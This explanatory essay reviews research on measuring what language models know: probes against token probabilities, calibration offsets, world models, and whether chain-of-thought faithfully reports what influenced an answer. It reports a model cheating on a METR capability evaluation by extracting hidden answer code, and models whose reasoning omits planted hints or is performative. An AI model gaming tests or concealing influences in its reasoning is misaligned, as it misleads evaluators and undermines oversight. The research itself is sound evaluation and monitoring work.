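The usual proxy for what a model knows is the share of questions it answers correctly. Whether that share is a lower bound on the model's knowledge depends on the test and on what "know" means. Many people treat it as one because a model might fail to give an answer it knows, but seems unlikely to keep giving correct answers it doesn't know. Models do fail to express some of what they encode, but they also give correct answers for reasons other than knowledge.

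### Ranking answers instead of counting them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that applies equally to a model's outputs and its activations. They collect plausible answers to a question and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf 1\left[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\right].$$

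Here $A$ is the set of correct answers to question $q$, $B$ is the set of incorrect ones, and $S$ is any method of scoring an answer with information from the model. $K_q$ is essentially an AUC for a single question, and it equals 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

The value depends on the scoring method. External methods use only token probabilities, and the researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Their internal method was a linear probe on the activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

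One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows the scores of three of the six.

| Scoring method | "Volvo Buses" | "Volvo" | "BMW" | Pairs ranked correctly |
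|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating it | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

Anyone who read only Gemma's answers would usually see "BMW" and conclude that it didn't know.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on who a person's spouse is, which company makes a product, what a musician's record label is and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had another language model grade them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. They trained the probe on questions about other people and things so that it could not learn the test answers.

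Averaged over the three models, $K$ was 40 per cent higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 per cent for Mistral and 14 per cent for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 per cent. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it.

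The 40 per cent gap that Gekhman and colleagues report could be too high or too low. They describe their result as a lower bound because a better internal method might find more knowledge. That is true of the internal score, but the gap also depends on the best external score, which they estimated from only three methods. A better external method would shrink the gap. Asking the model whether an answer was correct beat the other two external methods in every comparison, and it is the reason Llama's gap was so small.

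### Knowledge that the right prompt brings out

Some facts may seem hidden only because researchers asked about them in an unhelpful way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using only text outputs. (Three of them also worked on *Inside-Out*.) They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each fact in several ways, with eight responses to each prompt. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

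One study counts a fact as encoded if the model usually completes it correctly in at least one of two prompts that contain the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually answers four questions correctly, two in each direction. By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they did not know directly.

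Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt may often elicit knowledge that seems to be available only from activations. They did not test this on the questions from *Inside-Out*, so it remains a plausible explanation for part of the gap. Their own figure for encoding could be somewhat high, because a passage of about 100 words may help a model guess. They tried to prevent this by discarding facts whose answers were guessable from the passage, and they did not let the models reason during this part of the test.

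### A model that always says YES

A model can also fail a test because of how it turns its scores into an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns.

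The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. Its logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

A model that must choose between the two words says YES whenever the margin is above zero. If valid conclusions had margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, it would say YES to both, but a cutoff of 3 would separate them. Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern, with margins that were all positive and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cutoff on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. They got the same result without labelled examples by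 setting the cutoff at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

Larger models had less trouble with the cutoff:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
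| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on freely written answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who compared only those scores would conclude that the larger model was worse at logic.

### How the prompt moves the cutoff

The distance between the average margin and zero, called the offset, depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models on 120 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order of options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had an ordinary meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however well the margin ranked the conclusions. The ranking changed much less between prompts. Changing the wording could also reverse the direction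 of the offset, so that the same model went from answering all YES to answering all NO.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced the small model's offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised its accuracy to about 82 per cent. The ranking of the problems changed little (rank correlation 0.79), so the examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins relative to zero. Letting the model write out extended reasoning raised accuracy to 90 per cent, more than any cutoff achieved, presumably because the model did further work on the problem.

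A cutoff fitted for one prompt may not suit another. When Villuri and colleagues transferred cutoffs between wordings, accuracy was 77 to 83 per cent if the offsets were similar, but 63 to 75 per cent if they differed by two standard deviations. No cutoff helped when they used arbitrary labels, with "B" meaning that the premises supported the conclusion and "A" meaning they didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The model's activations may still have distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the model had attached the letters to the wrong answers.

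### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with the probe to find out why.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A different cutoff |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to activations |
| Undetected | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

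The small model's failure on the logic problems was mostly miscalibration. The probe's and the margin's AUCs differed by 0.076, which suggests that some information in the activations did not reach the margin. The data-processing inequality allows such a loss.

The probe's score on these problems partly reflects how plausible the conclusions sounded. Villuri and colleagues trained another probe on activations from prompts without the premises. The model could not have checked the logic without them, but this probe still scored 0.817. The false conclusions were made by adding "not", which often makes a sensible sentence sound odd. When the false conclusions instead swapped who did what to whom, the probe trained without premises fell to 0.592, while the one trained with premises scored 0.915.

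A maze task removed this clue completely. An ant started at the origin and moved, for example, three units left and two units up, and the model had to say whether a stated final position was correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe that received only the position scored exactly 0.500. The small model again said YES every time. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Neither did much better than chance on these longer paths, which also shows that the method doesn't produce high probe scores on every task.

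The gap of about 0.12 on the short paths is larger than the gap on the logic problems. Removing the wording clues therefore lowered all the scores but left more information that only the probe could find. This weakens the case that hidden knowledge is mostly a matter of cutoffs, although 0.704 is a modest score. For the long paths, "undetected" is safer than "absent", because a linear probe can miss information.

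### What remains of hidden knowledge

Researchers have often found that probes can identify correct answers when a model gives wrong ones. Villuri and colleagues argue that much of this apparently hidden knowledge is already present in the token probabilities, which many of those studies did not check. Their evidence supports this well for the logic problems, where the probe's advantage over the token-probability margin was only 0.008 in the 8B model. An auditor who can see token probabilities may therefore not need the activations for similar tasks.

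However, their result does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Moving a cutoff changes a model's answers but not the order of its scores, which is what Gekhman and colleagues compared. The external methods in *Inside-Out* also already used token probabilities, including the probability of "True", which is close to a yes/no margin. The two studies also used very different tasks. One had models check a conclusion against premises in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* required them to recall facts such as an obscure record label. More information may fail to reach the output when a model has to recall facts.

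Another problem arises when the model writes its own answers, because visible features of the text can predict correctness better than a probe does. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions, then predicted which ones were correct from ten such features, including length, format and whether the sentence was complete. With correctness labels based on keywords, the features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful labels from two language-model judges, the features scored 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so a probe could score well by detecting fragments, which is not evidence that the model knows the right conclusion.

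The candidate answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, so their wording can give fewer clues about which are correct, and the probe has to rank answers to the same question. But the paper's external baselines measure token probabilities, not features of the text. A text-only classifier trained on the same candidates would show how much the answers' wording contributes to the probe's performance.

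Even a probe that works for the right reasons may not detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling a stored association. The model produced false answers based on strong associations in much the same way as true ones. It might link "B58" to BMW by the same process that links Paris to France. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "BMW" a low score, so probes can sometimes distinguish such false answers from true ones.

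A probe may instead learn which questions are generally easy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by using a different model's activations to predict whether a model will be right. When the models disagreed, the model's own activations predicted correctness about 5 per cent better on factual questions, but no better in mathematics. This is some evidence that a model's activations contain specific information about what it knows, and that the effect is small and depends on the subject.

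Villuri and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, on artificial problems in English. The 0.6B model already had the large offset before it was trained to be an assistant, and the 4B model had almost none. Whether the offset affects the largest current models is unknown. Villuri and colleagues also did not alter the activations to see whether that would change the offset.

### Guessing and memorising

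Correct answers can also overstate knowledge. The model that always said YES judged 600 conclusions correctly, but its answers gave no evidence that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Its correct answers therefore shouldn't be counted as knowledge, though its 50 per cent score doesn't rule out that it had relevant information.

Test designers have a standard correction for guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and chooses at random among $m$ options for the rest, its expected score is

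$$s = k+\frac{1-k}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-1/m}{1-1/m}.$$

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70 per cent on a test with four options means that it knows about 60 per cent of the answers. This correction for guessing fails if the model has partial knowledge. Suppose it can always rule out two of the four options but never knows which of the other two is right. It will score about 50 per cent, which the correction converts to knowing about a third of the answers, although it knows none.

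Repeated sampling makes lucky guesses more likely. An answer the model gives once in 500 attempts has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000. In *Inside-Out*, picking a correct answer whenever the 1,000 samples contained one would have scored 44.3 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent when the model always chose the most probable token. Gekhman and colleagues note that some of the difference may come from guessing. A correct answer among many samples is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless there is a reliable way to pick it out.

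The test questions and their answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia passages because they wanted to find out what the models had memorised. On a maths test, memorised solutions would make a model appear able to solve problems that it can't.

### Definitions without understanding

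A good exam for people can be a poor one for language models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands the concept. The inference carries over to models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

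The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Some of their examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, which reduced the risk that the models had already seen them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40 per cent of those that involved editing one. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, wrote a poem that broke the scheme, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

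The models also misclassified examples about 27 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Part of this may be a cutoff problem like the one in the logic study, because the models had to judge whether each example was a true instance of the concept, but that can't explain the failures in writing and editing. All seven models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates, but the objection to using definitions as evidence of understanding doesn't depend on the exact rates.

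### Legal moves without a map

When a model nearly always makes legal moves in a game, researchers sometimes infer that it has a world model, an internal representation of an environment and its rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample using a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

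They then trained models to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions. The models also performed badly with detours. When the researchers replaced half of the turns with the legal turns that the model considered least likely, the shortest-route model completed no valid rides and the random-walk model completed 93 per cent. With three-quarters of the turns replaced, the random-walk model completed 51 per cent. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

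Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model.

| What the activations contained | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identifiable with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the encoded position usually changed the next move correctly | 14.9% | 94.0% |
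| Streets that a probe could recover | 23.5% | 89.2% |

The test in the second row edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. The random-walk model usually chose the move that would reach the destination from there, so it had a good map and used it.

The model made illegal turns because its activations stopped representing its position on the map correctly. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping directions in a small part of its activation vector. Late in a long ride, and far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a different intersection can become the strongest. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct position to the activations, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

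The shortest-route model's nearly perfect rate of legal turns therefore made its map seem better than it was, and the reconstruction understated the quality of the random-walk model's map. Vafa and colleagues had trained a probe that identified the shortest-route model's current intersection with 91 per cent accuracy overall, so that model's 12.7 per cent may partly reflect a different method or poor results on intersections that the taxis rarely visited.

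There are other ways to look for a world model besides checking predicted moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data, because a model that has learned Newton's laws should extrapolate in line with them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models on the same Manhattan rides to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. The maps reconstructed from their routes were more consistent with the real streets, a difference that next-turn accuracy would not reveal.

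A model's high score can depend heavily on being tested in familiar situations. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games. Those with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games. Balogh and Jelasity then used an opponent that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, this opponent forced an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86 per cent of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

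The chess models may have failed in these cases despite having information about the board. In another attack on the same model, a probe's reading of the board ruled out about 81 per cent of the illegal moves that the model made. Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the probe's reading and the model's choice of move, so the model seems to have made little use of the information that the probe decoded.

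### Cheating on a capability test

A model that acts on a computer can also get correct results by breaking the rules. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

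The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

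The first and last rows treat the cheating attempts as missing data and show the worst and best cases, in which the model would have failed or solved all of them without cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it honestly in three and cheats in four. Without cheating, it would have solved between three and seven. The lower figure is a reliable minimum only if the testers caught every cheat, because an undetected one counts as an honest success. Discarding the attempts means assuming that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. METR had particular reason to doubt that assumption, because discarding them left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

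How to score cheating also depends on what the test is for. An employer testing whether a model can write a program properly should count an exploit as a failure, while an investigator testing whether the model could break out of a restricted computer system should count some of the same exploits as evidence that it could.

### When a score is a lower bound

A correct answer can be good evidence of knowledge under one definition and poor evidence under another. The table applies to samples large enough that chance variation can be ignored.

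| What "the model knows it" means | The score is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt leads the model to recall the fact | A lower bound, after ruling out guesses and outside help | The test question is one such prompt |
| The activations contain information about the answer | A lower bound on that information, if the score is better than chance | The model computes its answer from its activations |
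| The model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one | Neither | It may give one correct answer and rank another below a mistake |
| The model answers correctly in every phrasing and direction | An upper bound, if the test uses one of those phrasings | It cannot pass all the phrasings more often than it passes one of them |
| The model can apply the concept, or has an accurate map | Neither | It may define the concept but misapply it, or have a map but lose its place |

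A correct answer can come from a guess or from outside help, such as an answer in the prompt, a search tool or a flaw in the test environment. Guessing is easiest to rule out when a question has many possible answers. A model that correctly names the makers of 50 obscure buses almost certainly has information about them, but one that gets 50 out of 100 yes/no questions right may have no information about the subject.

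A low score limits how much a model can know only if knowing a fact means answering correctly in every phrasing. By that definition, a model that answers 20 per cent of questions correctly in one phrasing knows at most 20 per cent of the facts. It could still recall many of the others with a better prompt, or encode answers that it would not produce in 1,000 attempts.

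## Written reasoning as evidence of what the model has concluded

A chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Investigators use it to find out what influenced the answer and when the model settled on it. The text can be right about one and misleading about the other. A model might mention that the user seems to prefer option B and still work through the problem before choosing. It might also settle on B immediately and then write a page comparing all four options.

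### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question, so that they already know what the influence was. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. For example, Young told a model that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, or that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation.

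If a model answered A without the hint and C with it, Young counted the answer as influenced. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the chain of thought and judged whether it presented the answer as depending on the hint. The result is

$$Se\approx\frac{\text{influenced answers whose text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

This estimates the proxy's sensitivity directly, because the influence was present in every case that the formula counts.

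In an earlier experiment of the same kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints that changed its answer and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent, according to Young. Young's models acknowledged 69.7 per cent overall, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count predicted almost none of this variation. R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed.

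The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

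The figure in the first row may be somewhat too low, because models sometimes change an answer for unrelated reasons, such as a small change in the prompt. If this happens on 6 per cent of questions and a third of the new answers match the hint by chance, these coincidences would make up 2 per cent of all runs. The claim about an earlier answer changed the result in only about 11 per cent of runs, so nearly a fifth of those changes would be coincidences, which the judge would mostly count as missing acknowledgements. Removing them would raise the rate from 35.5 to about 43 per cent, still the lowest in the table.

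The choice of judge matters more. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 influenced answers. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent, the same search combined with a panel of language models in 82.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7 per cent. For the professor hint, the combined method found them in 97.3 per cent and Sonnet in 53.9 per cent. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention might be enough for a reader looking for anything suspicious, but not for someone auditing why the model chose C.

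### False acknowledgements

A hint experiment leaves out cases where the hint did not change the answer, so it measures sensitivity but not specificity. Counting acknowledgements in ordinary transcripts gives a lower bound on how often hints or other cues influence answers only if models rarely acknowledge cues that had no effect. A model can acknowledge such a cue without intending to mislead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may reach an answer by itself and mention the hint only when checking it.

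Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, shows how much a prompt can affect whether models mention hints. With an ordinary prompt, 11 models mentioned planted hints in 20.7 per cent of trials. That figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with Young's. When the prompt told the models to look for hints and report them, they mentioned the hint every time. But when given the same instruction on 220 questions without a hint, they appeared to report one 68.2 per cent of the time.

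If a tenth of questions contained a hint, models given that instruction would report one in about 71 per cent of questions. That figure would be an upper bound on the share of questions with hints, because no hint goes unmentioned, but it would be nearly useless. The 68.2 per cent is probably too high, since Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also occur in "I notice no hints". The instruction also changed the behaviour that the experiment was meant to measure. Models followed the misleading hints 23.7 percentage points more often, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

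Suppose 2 per cent of a model's transcripts acknowledge deferring to an expert, and none of these acknowledgements are false. If the model acknowledges 70 per cent of its deferrals, it defers in about 3 per cent of transcripts. If it acknowledges only 25 per cent, it defers in 8 per cent. This calculation assumes that models acknowledge influences in ordinary use about as often as they acknowledge planted hints.

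### Influences that arrive less openly

A deployed model often learns what its user wants from emails, files or notes, which are less conspicuous than a hint in an exam question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained a cue about the side the user favoured. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference.

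When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the model had stated in its chain of thought a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this less often when the cue came from a tool than when the user supplied the same text, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

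Here too, some statements may be missing because the model agreed with the cue by coincidence. Each question came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues would agree with them half the time. The models agreed with the cue 43 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on where it appeared and how explicit it was. Gema and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had not taken a firm side without a cue, which makes coincidences less likely, but a slight lean could still have determined the model's answer. If cues from tools influence answers less, more of the agreement with them is coincidental, which would explain part of the gap.

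Sensitivity also depends on which text the investigator can read, since many services show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 influenced answers for words referring to the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, and only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent.

Activations can reveal some of what both texts leave out. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect chains of thought labelled unfaithful in five benchmark datasets, based on how activations change from layer to layer and over the course of the reasoning. With Qwen3, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.749, so it still misjudged about a quarter of cases. A language model that read only the text averaged 0.575, and guessing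 would score 0.5.

### When the text reveals the answer

The hint experiments don't show when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They took the first part of a chain of thought, such as the first 20 per cent, and tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer from it.

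The first method was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines their activations. The researchers used it because a linear probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance. In the second, forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the answer the model had committed to, or replied "N/A" if there was none yet.

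MMLU-Redux questions cover 57 school and professional subjects and mostly require recall. GPQA-Diamond questions are graduate-level science problems that usually take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, but the monitor could not identify it until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

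To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose as the text went on. In the table, a value near zero means that the two accuracies rose at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
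| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the text and the activations moved together almost exactly on the harder questions, but for GPT-OSS they matched less well. The measure also ignores any constant lead, so a probe that was always 20 points ahead of the monitor would score zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor.

When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe gave its eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent from the beginning. By contrast, the probe's prediction changed during R1's answer to a question about a line of Python code. R1 first favoured the answer that is right for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote about how Python 3 differs, and the prediction changed at about the same point.

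Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind performative. In 215 of 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These responses contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and changes of course per step as the rest. So when R1 writes "wait, let me reconsider", that is some evidence that it was uncertain during that response. It is poor evidence of exactly when the answer changed, because the researchers found no consistent relationship between the timing of such remarks and jumps in the probe's prediction.

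The monitor's instructions may widen the gap on easy questions. It had to wait until the text committed to an answer, so it measures when the model discloses its answer, and a reader willing to guess could often do so sooner. The gap is also not entirely absent on hard questions. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 80 per cent confident on GPQA-Diamond and used the probe's answer, they kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the text. On MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95 per cent kept the same share of accuracy and saved 68 per cent. (The paper's summary gives savings of up to 30 and 80 per cent.)

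### Decisions before any reasoning

In some tasks, a probe can predict what a model will do before the model has written a word. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a music player, or replies without one. They trained linear probes on activations from two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first token of reasoning. With two models and two sets of requests, the probes' AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.90 in the other.

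The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time. Some of this success may come from recognising the type of request, since the prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool exists. In the remaining cases, fewer than a fifth of the total, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

The researchers then steered the models with the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. The steering flipped 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the steering strength. A vector from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the mismatch in its chain of thought, then concluded that the right action was to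 set the volume to 100. The chain of thought included a reason for the decision but didn't mention the steering that had caused it.

The flips are good evidence that the direction influences tool use, but weaker evidence that the model had decided in advance. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote, so the flips could have come from its effect on each new sentence. An experiment that changed only the activations before the first generated token, then let the model reason normally, would test the early state more directly.

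### Reading the next word instead of the decision

A probe can predict a model's final answer without detecting a decision. Suppose a model is working out who owns a boat and is about to write "Bob". Its activations must contain information about "Bob", whether it is going to accept him or rule him out. If the final answer is Bob, a probe for that answer will look successful even if it detects only the next word.

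Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used artificial problems in which a model had to choose among several candidates. They found the places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At each place, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

| Model | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
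|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |

The gap is the first probe's margin above chance minus the second's. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe was right 18.2 per cent of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3 per cent four tokens before, and 85.7 per cent one token before. The probe detected an artificial answer signal that the researchers added at a tenth of its full strength, so it was not simply too weak, but it might still miss a natural signal with a different form.

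The findings on MMLU still stand. When Han and colleagues applied the same test to Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Task difficulty is a plausible explanation. On the artificial problems, Llama scored 17.8 per cent, about chance, when it had to answer immediately and 51.1 per cent when it could write out its reasoning, so it could hardly have settled on the answer beforehand. On MMLU, models made to answer immediately often give the same answer they reach after reasoning.

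Even on MMLU, a readable answer may be a first impression that the model would still revise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, therefore measure when the model's preference stops changing. They use token probabilities and no probe. At each token $t$ before the answer appears, they calculate

$$\delta_t=\ln P(\text{yes}\mid\text{text so far})-\ln P(\text{no}\mid\text{text so far}),$$

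where "yes" and "no" stand for complete phrases that would state the verdict. The model has committed at the first token where $\delta_t$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88 per cent to 12, and continues to favour that answer until the model writes it.

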